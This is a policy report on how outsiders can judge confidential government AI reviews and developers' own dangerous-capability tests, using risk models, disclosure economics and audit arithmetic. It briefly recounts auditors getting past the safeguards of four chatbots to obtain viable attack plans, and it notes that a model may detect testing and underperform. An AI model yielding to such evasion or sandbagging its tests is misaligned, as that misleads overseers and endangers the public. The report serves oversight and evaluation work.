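# Judging confidential government AI risk reviews and developers' own dangerous-capability tests

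## Who tests dangerous capabilities, and who sees the results

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests themselves, and so do a few oversight bodies, which are public bodies that assess AI models or developers. Only some oversight bodies have legal power to compel cooperation. This report refers throughout to two oversight bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and a small centre in the US Commerce Department. The US centre was known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

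Little of this work is published in full, which creates two separate problems. The first is that outsiders have to judge a government overseer without seeing its work. A government may keep its tests, findings and reasoning confidential, a broad term that also covers trade secrets and unpublished official papers. Some of the material may be classified, which means that national security law restricts who may read it. In the US, for example, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The National Security Agency has a key role in the programme, but *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

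The other problem is that a regulator usually learns about a developer's tests from the developer. A developer report is the developer's own account of its tests and risk judgements, either published alongside a model (a system card) or filed with a regulator (a model report). A summary is a shortened developer report that gives the conclusions without the full methods, transcripts or data, so an official who relies on one has to judge work they haven't seen. Both problems can occur together. If an overseer relies on summaries and then keeps its own verdict secret, the public can't see the verdict, and the overseer reached it without seeing the full evidence.

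### A risk model, worked through

A test result means little without an account of how the capability would lead to harm. A risk model is a written account of who acts, what steps they take, how likely each step is, and which capability level matters. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One covers ransomware attacks on small companies, and a simplified version of it is a useful example.

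The attacker is a group at level OC3, the middle of a scale that runs from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the most capable states). It breaks in through a flaw in an application that faces the public internet, spreads through the firm's network, copies the data, encrypts the originals, and demands money both to unlock the files and to keep them private. Murray and colleagues multiply four factors to get the damage to expect in a year:

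expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. In an invented example, a hundred groups each make 20 attempts a year. They get in 5% of the time, spread and copy the data in half of those cases, and then encrypt it successfully in 80% of the remaining cases. That gives 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2% per attempt, or 40 successful attacks a year. At $200,000 each, the yearly damage is $8 million.

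The skill these groups lack is writing the exploit, the code that turns a software flaw into a way in. If an AI model supplies that skill and the first step then works 15% of the time, damage triples to $24 million. If the model also saves enough labour for each group to try twice as often, damage reaches $48 million, even though the exploits are no better.

A threshold is the capability level at which a developer or government says extra safeguards or restrictions apply. In the example, it might read "can write a working exploit for a newly disclosed flaw without expert help". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the developer Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks, while Meta's framework refers to vulnerabilities that expert teams would need a month or more, on average, to find. An early OpenAI framework proposed a doubling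 of operators' productivity, but the company later dropped the figure. None of these thresholds is a level of damage. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) mainly criticize current practice because developers set thresholds for capability, which is only the source of the risk. The ransomware arithmetic supports their criticism, since the same exploit-writing skill was associated with $24 million or $48 million of damage, depending on how often the attackers tried.

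### From transcript to summary

In another invented case, a developer tests its new model on this skill. It prepares 40 target systems, each with a planted flaw, and lets the model attack each one ten times. The raw output is 400 transcripts, which record every command the model issued and every error it got back. An expert who reads them can see why an attempt failed. The model may have refused, run out of time, or written an exploit that was wrong by one character, or a tool may have crashed.

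Scoring removes most of the detail about what a model did during a test. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year of testing, describes "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find a string hidden in the target system and a program checks whether it did. A refusal, a crash and a near miss all score zero unless the testers award partial points, which the institute suggests as an option. For open-ended written answers, a second AI model does the marking using a rubric written by experts, which introduces marking errors. The institute warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

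A score also depends on elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, retries or further training. Suppose the model breaks into 12 of the 40 systems. That result is weaker evidence of the model's limits if the developer spent an afternoon on prompts than if it spent a month on fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated attacker could. A low score is therefore only a minimum estimate of the model's ability, and readers who don't know how much elicitation was done can't tell how much more the model could do.

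Next somebody has to decide whether 12 out of 40 falls below the threshold. This is a judgement about the risk model as much as about the score, and experts disagree about it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity specialists to estimate the factors of one risk model from benchmark results, over two rounds with a discussion in between. Their estimates of quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The benchmarks also had gaps, such as social engineering. Someone who reads only that a model is "below threshold" learns about neither the disagreement nor the gaps. In many companies the reasoning may not even be written down. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks often fail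 to link a capability explicitly to its possible impact in the world.

The developer writes its report after the judgement is made, and chooses what goes in it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed then available, and found all three weak on examples of the test material and on detailed elicitation conditions. A reader would need both to interpret the 12 out of 40. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises the larger worry that readers can rarely tell from public information whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

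The regulator may eventually receive only a single sentence reporting that the model did not reach the developer's threshold for serious cyber risk. Nobody can work out from that sentence the figures of 12 and 40, the number of attempts, whether the safeguards were on, or whether one of the company's own experts disagreed. The regulator's legal powers determine how much more it can ask for.

### Independent of whom

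The obvious way to check a self-reported result is a repeat test, in which someone other than the developer tests the same capability with the same or a different method. Its value depends partly on the tester's independence, which can refer to at least three relationships.

Independence usually means independence from the developer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the watchdog of the US Congress, was about as independent as a tester can be when it tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It didn't tell the companies, so they had no chance to steer the exercise. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that all four models at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. The testers got round the safeguards each time, and outside experts confirmed that the resulting attack plans were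 viable. But the GAO ran only one test per model and saw only what a customer sees.

An outside evaluator's access level is what it may see and do, from ordinary use of the model up to access to its internals, training records and staff. In a voluntary system, only the developer can grant the higher levels. AISI asks developers for a version of the model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, and regular technical talks with their own testers. An evaluator that needs this access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They propose assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit supports based on its access, depth and independence, so that readers can at least see which kind of audit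 they are relying on.

Independence from government matters when the tester is part of the government. In November 2026, La Nación carried a story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, in which two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money, and both views could be right. The anonymous sources described a reporting arrangement, and the story gives no example of a changed finding.

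An auditor paid by the company it audits may want to be hired again, and Brundage and colleagues point out that this pressure remains even when the fee does not depend on the result. Rules in other fields treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees as a threat to the firm's independence. AI has so few leading developers that a specialist auditor could hardly stay under such a limit. Public funding would remove the dependence on clients, but the auditor would then depend on a public budget.

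The AI Security Institute's leaders also have ties of their own. It lists a chief technology officer who once led the governance team at OpenAI and now also advises the prime minister, and an interim director who came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Such careers provide the expertise that testing needs, but they also link the institute to a developer and to other parts of government, and full independence would require separation from both.

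### Reasons for secrecy

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, most clearly the risk of misuse. A detailed risk model for a biological attack is close to a plan for one, and AISI says its risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them. The GAO withheld its prompts, the attack details and which model produced which results.

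A second reason to withhold details is that they can help attackers break safeguards. For example, attackers could use a list of the requests that set off an alarm to work out which ones to rephrase. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to publish less about their systems and risks for this reason.

Test questions also need to be kept from developers. Once a test circulates, its questions can end up in training data, and a later model may score well on them without having the general skill, or learn to refuse just those questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISSI, said the questions were kept private because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. AISI wants guarantees that companies will not log its test sessions, and it does not want to reveal its full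 methods to them.

Trade secrecy protects the developer, whose unreleased models and training methods are very valuable to rivals. AISI gives each main company and each pre-release test a code name, and limits access to named lists of staff.

People sometimes use these four grounds to justify more secrecy than they support. The risk of misuse is a reason to keep an attack recipe from the public, but a poor reason to keep the number of attempts from a regulator whose staff have security clearance. The risk that a developer will train to the test justifies hiding the questions from that developer, but generally not hiding the score from everyone else. One harder case is the exact prompt that got past a safeguard. It records how the tester elicited the capability, but others could use it to do harm, so the tester may have to describe it without printing it. A body's budget and its rules for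 reaching a decision seldom fall under any of the four grounds, and keeping them secret can hide poor work.

### Four things to measure about an overseer

A testing body's resources are the easiest thing to see about it. AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Such figures can show that a body is too small for its task, but not that a large one does the task well.

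The quality of the process depends on whether the testing body fixes its methods and scoring before it sees the model, compares models with human baselines, and keeps the tasks it used for tuning prompts separate from the tasks it scores. AISI has described all three practices. But a published procedure only shows what testers intend to do. Somebody has to check that they followed it, because they may not under deadline pressure. AISI estimates that its lightest automated tests take a week or two, including quality checks and reporting, and its deepest ones take several weeks.

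Findings cover what the body discovered and whether it was right. Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and CAISI with finding problems before release that developers then fixed. Outsiders can examine such findings when someone publishes them, but the Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

The last measure is effectiveness, which here always means the difference an oversight body makes to risk compared with what would have happened without it. It matters most because the other three are worth having only for its sake. A well-funded, careful body that reaches correct findings has no effect on risk if no developer or minister acts on them. It could also do harm if its approval leads people to drop precautions they would otherwise have kept.

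It is also the hardest to observe, because nobody can see what would have happened without the oversight. In the ransomware model, an overseer might persuade the developer to block exploit-writing, which would bring expected damage from $24 million back down to $8 million. Crediting the overseer with the $16 million reduction requires knowing that the developer would not have added the block anyway, and that the attackers did not move to another AI model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that freely downloadable models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so the second condition may not hold for long.

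Ransomware incidents happen often enough to count. Murray, Barrett and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses do not change, somebody can review the model, though they also say that data on harm traceable to AI is still scarce. Rare catastrophes provide much less evidence. Suppose an overseer halves the yearly chance of a disaster, from 2% to 1%. The probability of ten years without a disaster is then about 90% with the overseer and about 82% without it, so ten such years would favour the belief that the overseer works by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

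## What a verdict or a summary can prove by itself

The strength of a verdict as evidence about an AI model depends on how likely the verdict would be if the model were dangerous, compared with how likely it would be if the model were safe. A regulator who reads only "below the threshold" usually knows neither probability.

### How often a test misses

In a hypothetical case, 20% of new models are over the danger threshold and the rest are safe. The test produces a "below" report for 95% of the safe models and, wrongly, for 30% of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 760 of the 800 safe ones and 60 of the 200 dangerous ones get a "below" report. The regulator therefore sees 820 "below" reports, 60 of them wrong, so a model with such a report has about a 7% chance of being dangerous.

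Now suppose the test misses 80% of dangerous models, perhaps because the developer made little effort at elicitation. The same 760 safe models come back "below", but so do 160 dangerous ones, and the chance of danger after a reassuring report is about 17%. This report could be identical to the one from the better test, even though that one lowers the regulator's estimate by almost two thirds and this one barely changes it. The share of safe models that get a "below" report matters much less. With the earlier miss rate, reducing that share from 95% to 80% would raise the chance of danger from 7% to just under 9%. A regulator who can get only one more number from a developer should therefore ask for the miss rate.

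Developers can estimate a test's miss rate with a positive control, which means running the test on a reference model that they already know has the capability and counting how often the test fails to detect it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, claims that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the resulting rate. The real miss rate is higher than the measured one if the new model recognises that it is being tested and underperforms, while the reference model does its best.

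The acceptable miss rate depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Kaur's rule is to release a model only when the odds of danger are no higher than the harm from an unnecessary delay divided by the harm from releasing a dangerous model. If a dangerous release is a hundred times as harmful as a delay, the odds must fall to 1 to 100. In the invented case they start at 1 to 4, so a "below" report has to reduce them 25-fold. Only a test that misses no more than 3.8% of dangerous models can do that. A test that misses 30% reduces them about threefold.

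A report can also overstate how much testing there was. Suppose a model attacks 40 target systems ten times each and never gets in. If all 400 attempts were independent, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the model's success rate on such systems is below 0.75%. But if the ten attempts on any one system always turn out the same way, there are only 40 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 7%. Kaur found this ambiguity in the published report on Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and counted four on which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. But it sampled five responses per prompt, so readers can't work out from the report how often a single response was harmful, which is what matters to users.

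For Kaur, a clean result can still have value. If a model misbehaves on 1 in 100 prompts, 299 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly clearing it below 5%. If it misbehaves on 1 in 10,000, the same standard requires almost 30,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100. These rates are assumptions because published estimates are sparse. Better estimates would be unlikely to close such a wide gap, but more skilled testing might. Kaur calculates that if an expert campaign would break 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model provides as much evidence as about 4,400 routine prompts. If the campaign would break 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence, because it is equally likely to fail against either kind of model.

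Success in a test is much easier to interpret than failure. If a model writes a working exploit and somebody else can reproduce it, the model has the capability, regardless of how often the test misses capabilities that are there.

### Test set-ups left out of the summary

Developers usually run a test with several set-ups, which differ in the prompts, the tools and the number of retries. Suppose a developer tries five independent set-ups on a dangerous model, and each has a 30% chance of missing the danger. The chance that all five detect it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. There is therefore about an 83% chance that at least one set-up gives a reassuring result, which the developer can put in its summary.

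A safe model will also almost always produce at least one reassuring result. So if the developer reports only its most reassuring set-up, and the starting chance of danger is again 20%, a "below" report leaves a 17% chance of danger, which is no better than the test that missed 80% of dangerous models. If the regulator knew that all five set-ups had come back "below", the chance would be under 0.1%, though probably higher in practice because real set-ups share weaknesses. For example, all five may lack the same tool, or the model may refuse in all of them. If the five always failed together, they would amount to one test, and the chance of danger would be back at 7%.

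This can happen even if the developer is honest. Its staff may believe that the set-up in which the model did badly was sound and the others were faulty.

A developer that had to report every test set-up and its miss rate could still choose the test. Suppose 80% of models are safe, and the regulator allows a release whenever the chance of danger is 10% or less. The developer could design a test that passes every safe model and misses 44% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator approves it. Under its own rule, the regulator would approve 89% of models, although only 80% are safe. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. A regulator can prevent it by setting a maximum miss rate in advance.

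### Whether silence is bad news

According to a well-known argument, regulators shouldn't need to worry much about omissions. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that buyers will assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, so sellers will leave nothing out.

Suppose five developers hold verified results that put the yearly chance of serious harm from their models at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If they all stay silent, a regulator can only assign each the average, 3%. The developer at 1% therefore does better by publishing. The average of the remaining four is then 3.5%, so the developer at 2% publishes too. This continues until only the developer at 5% is silent, and the regulator correctly infers that its risk is 5%. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked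 for AI, a regulator could ask for results and treat any refusal as an admission.

The argument needs several assumptions, and AI testing satisfies only some of them. Developers generally want regulators to think their models are safe, so the regulator knows the direction of their bias. However, the argument also assumes that the seller can withhold information but cannot lie, and a regulator with only a summary can't check whether its figures are true.

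The buyer must also be able to tell when something is missing. *Good News and Bad News* acknowledges that the model assumes buyers can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." A regulator usually can't, because it doesn't know how many set-ups the developer tried. The article also considers a case similar to a summary, where the buyer has time for only some of the seller's data. The seller then shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that every missing item is no better than the worst one shown. It is sensible to read a summary this way, but only if the reader knows how many items are missing.

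For silence to imply bad news, disclosure must also do the seller little harm, and in AI it can enable misuse or expose trade secrets. A developer may therefore have an innocent reason to stay silent. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may also hold back stress tests because the results look bad, and an outsider can't tell which reason applies. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four graduated levels of disclosure, under which a developer could give prompts or transcripts to vetted outsiders without publishing them. Confidential disclosure carries less risk than publication, so a regulator has more reason than the public to treat silence as bad news.

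Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would not hurt the company's earnings if released. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with the example of a seller whose quality test sometimes gives no clear result. If the seller publishes nothing, buyers can't tell whether the result was bad or unclear, so the seller publishes good results and withholds bad ones.

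In the AI case, suppose again that 20% of models are dangerous. If every developer had a conclusive result and published it only when it showed the model was safe, every silent developer's model would be dangerous. If only 70% of tests were conclusive, the silent group would include all the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones. A silent developer's model would then have a 45% chance of being dangerous. If only 30% were conclusive, the chance would be 26%, not far above the original 20%. A developer can therefore stay silent more safely when outsiders know less about whether it has evidence.

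Dye's case fits AI testing better than the original argument does. Outsiders know that the large developers test their models, but they generally don't know which tests the developers ran, how many they ran, or whether the results were clear. Developers may also avoid finding out whether their models have dangerous capabilities. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) cites earlier theory in which sellers choose not to collect data on quality so that nobody can ask for it later.

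One remedy is to make public that the evidence exists, even when its content is secret. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that a firm in his model withholds less when investors are more likely to learn whether it has received information. A register of tests, filed before the developer runs them, would have a similar effect. If the developer registered five set-ups but its summary covered only one, the regulator could ask about the other four. The regulator would also know if the developer had planned no tests.

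Even when all the theoretical conditions hold, people don't read silence as harshly as they should. Jin and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for high guesses and receivers for accurate ones, so in theory a receiver who hears nothing should always guess 1.

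Senders revealed 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time, 2s 45% of the time and 1s 11%. Receivers who heard nothing guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, the hidden numbers averaged 2.6 and the guesses 3.4, so senders with low numbers gained by staying silent. Receivers did better when they learned the true number after every round. An AI regulator seldom gets such feedback, because it may never learn what a silent developer knew. Professional regulators may be more suspicious than students playing for small sums, but the experiment suggests that officials will not learn to distrust silence on their own and need a written rule requiring it.

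### Statements nobody can check

Readers often have no way to check a one-line assurance from a developer or from a secret government review. Economists call such a statement cheap talk if the speaker also loses nothing by lying. How much it can convey depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describes the two extremes. If their interests are identical, the speaker can reveal everything and be believed, but if their interests are directly opposed, nothing the speaker says carries any information.

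Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between and showed that the speaker will reveal only which of several broad ranges the truth falls in. Suppose a model's safety lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The regulator wants to act on the true value, and the developer wants it to act as if the model were 0.1 safer. The regulator can't take an exact figure at face value, because the developer would always add a little. The most it can reliably learn from the developer is whether the model's safety is above or below 0.3.

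The regulator acts on the middle of that range, 0.65, when it hears the upper grade, and on 0.15 when it hears the lower one. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 would like the regulator to act on 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the grades. Developers above 0.3 prefer the upper grade and those below it prefer the lower one, so both report honestly. If the developer wanted to add 0.25 or more to the true value, even two grades could not be relied on.

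A verdict of "above" or "below" also has two grades, and the theory gives a reason to interpret it carefully. In the example, the developer's bias puts the honest dividing line at 0.3, so even if the official threshold were 0.5, "safe enough" would still cover everything from 0.3 upwards. A government reviewer shares the public's interest in avoiding catastrophe, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment or protect an industry, so its unexplained verdicts could be informative but too generous.

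If a secret reviewer announces that it passed eight models and failed two, the public can't tell whether it failed the right two. A reviewer under pressure could pass a dangerous model and fail a safe one without changing the totals. Announcing that a developer took part in a review tells the public even less. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviews by outside evaluators working inside a developer, warns that people may mistake participation for proof of good practice. It also describes a fuller public summary that would cover the scope of the review, the access the evaluators had, their main findings and the uncertainties. The supporting evidence would stay private, so readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would know what the evaluators could have found.

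Most real statements fall between cheap talk and verified disclosure, because lying carries some penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) models speakers who can lie but are penalized for it, for instance because random audits may expose them. Almost all of them exaggerate. The listener expects this and discounts what it hears, so an honest speaker would seem worse than it is. The listener can still tell apart speakers with poor results, but those with good results cluster at the highest claims, where it can't fully distinguish them. As the penalty for lying grows, statements come closer to the truth.

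A regulator should therefore expect the strongest AI safety claims to be the least useful for telling developers apart. Heavier penalties for false claims would help, but only if someone has a reasonable chance of discovering that a claim is false.

### What random checks can find

Suppose a developer submits 100 test results, five of them misreported, and the regulator rechecks ten at random. It has a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to recheck 45. If only one result is false, rechecking ten finds it 10% of the time, and that result may decide whether the model is over the threshold. Random checks are therefore much more likely to expose widespread misreporting than a single important lie. A regulator can improve its odds by always checking the results on which the verdict depends and choosing the rest at random.

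These figures assume that a recheck always exposes a false result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) drops that assumption in an example about data protection audits. Each year, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one year and 69% over three. The paper concludes that better detection and better-targeted checks help more than extra auditors. AI tests are also difficult to recheck because two honest testers may get different figures by using different methods.

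Checks can also work without finding anything, by deterring misreporting in the first place. Game theorists study this in inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces somebody who may break the rules. The basic condition is that a developer will report honestly if:

gain from misreporting < chance of detection × penalty

If a developer would gain $50 million from the five false results, and the regulator rechecks ten, the penalty has to be above $120 million to deter this. For a single false result worth the same, it has to be above $500 million. The developer must not know which results the regulator will check, much as bank supervisors have kept stress-test models secret so that banks can't prepare for them.

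Raising the penalty may not reduce misreporting if the regulator can also adjust how often it checks. Suppose a check costs the regulator $1 million and always exposes a false report, and exposing one is worth $10 million to the regulator. Checking is worthwhile only if at least 10% of developers misreport. If misreporting gains a developer $50 million and the penalty is $200 million, misreporting pays only when the chance of a check is below 25%. The only stable outcome is that 10% of developers misreport and the regulator checks 25% of all developers. If the penalty doubles, the regulator needs to check only 12.5% to deter misreporting, so it checks less often and 10% of developers still misreport.

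*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this result, known as the paradox of penalties, and reports that researchers have debated whether it holds when the game is repeated or has many players. AI regulators deal with the same few developers repeatedly, so the simple version may not apply to them. A law that fixed the rate of checks in advance would avoid the paradox, because the regulator could no longer check less often when fines went up.

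The regulator could recheck all 100 results it received and still miss any set-up that the developer left out. And if the developer honestly reports a weak test, rechecking it with the same method will confirm the result without fixing the weakness.

### Years without a catastrophe

A few years without a catastrophe can't show that the risk is low, though an overseer's supporters may point to such a record. Suppose the overseer has existed for three years, and that the risk of catastrophe is the same every year and independent from one year to the next. If the yearly risk were 63%, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, three such years therefore rule out only yearly risks above 63%. The actual risk may be far lower, but ruling out a yearly risk above 10% would take 29 years without a catastrophe, and ruling out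 one above 1% would take 299.

Even the 63% limit depends on the risk staying constant, which is a poor assumption for AI because the models change every few months. If the models of the first two years couldn't have caused a catastrophe, only the third year counts as a test, and one quiet year is compatible with a risk of up to 95% at the same confidence level. The record also puts no limit on next year's risk if next year's models can do things earlier ones couldn't.

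Outsiders would learn much more from a catastrophe than they do from its absence. In the earlier example of an overseer that may have halved a yearly risk of 2%, a single catastrophe would count against the halving by about 2 to 1, far more than ten years without one count in its favour. Kaur found the same imbalance in tests for rare harms. When the harm rate in question is 1 in 10,000, one harmful output among 520 prompts provides about 26 times as much evidence as no harmful outputs.

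Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so counting them could provide evidence sooner. But developers would have to record and report them, and a fall in the count could mean either that the models had become safer or that developers had stopped reporting.

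## What public records reveal about the secret US review of AI models

In the summer of 2026 the US government set up a new review of AI models before their release, and it has published almost nothing about how the review works. Outsiders have an executive order, a few official letters, the papers from a lawsuit, and a list of documents the government refuses to release. None of these contains a test result, but together they show who has authority over the review and when parts of it began.

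### The text of the order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order's third section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for cooperating with developers.

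A classified testing process measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The wording does not make clear whether the NSA director decides the general threshold, the status of each model, or both.

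The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", though people often describe them as a period before public release. The public gets the model after the partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage may take.

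The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, and no clause requires a report to Congress or the public. The testing covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, examined the order in July. Its *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. The review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the testers had too little time. The service also warned that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

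Ten days after the order, the government showed that it had stronger powers. According to the nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit discussed below, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive to Anthropic on 12 June, and within ninety minutes the company had suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Late that month, OpenAI limited its new models to partners vetted by the government, without any public order.

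The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concludes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The June directive supports this view, since a developer that refuses a review now knows the government can shut down access by other means. But the directive relied on export law and predated the framework. Public records don't show what any developer was told when asked to take part.

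### CAISI's published evaluations stop

The US testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), used to publish some of its work, including evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, also lists a study of industry practice based on workshops and a literature review, and an agreement to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies buy.

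The DeepSeek evaluations were useful for judging CAISI's work because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anybody with enough computing power can download a model and repeat a test. Outsiders could not check CAISI's work with unreleased American models this way. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

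In May, shortly before the publications stopped, NIST (2026) announced new agreements that supported testing in classified settings. It said that developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The centre's evidence was therefore probably improving at about the time the public lost access to it.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, cited that story in a 26 June letter to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) refers to reports that officials had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help researchers, and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the centre continue its work and to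 allow publication "to the extent possible". He did not ask who had given the instruction or why, and he set no deadline for a reply.

The instruction is known only from press reports. Its apparent effect lasted, since the Associated Press was still reporting in November that the centre had stopped publishing. According to N+'s version of that story, *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, the centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. The centre might have published less anyway because it kept losing leaders and staff, so the lack of publications in November doesn't prove that the June instruction was still in force.

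### The framework and the lawsuit

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told the news site Axios that the framework was complete, but would not describe it. The official said that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, several large technology companies went to Washington to review the "current draft", Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. If the framework was still a draft, the companies it affected could suggest changes while the public couldn't read it.

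On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone the right to request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) went to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and near-identical letters went to the Treasury and two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The group excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds from its request.

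The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the export-control bureau missed the ten-day legal deadline for answering the request for faster handling, and the science office asked for the letter to be delivered again. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked a federal court in Washington for an injunction requiring the release of the records by the end of the month.

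Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking, that an official had described the framework as unclassified, and that the government had already shown it to companies. It says the motion is urgent because new models were passing through the review every few weeks, so the rules could be out of date before an ordinary lawsuit ended. It also cites Congress's pending decision on whether to renew a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share cyber threat information. The government had said that GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities created under the same order, depended on that law.

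The first records, 132 pages from the science office, arrived in mid-September with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

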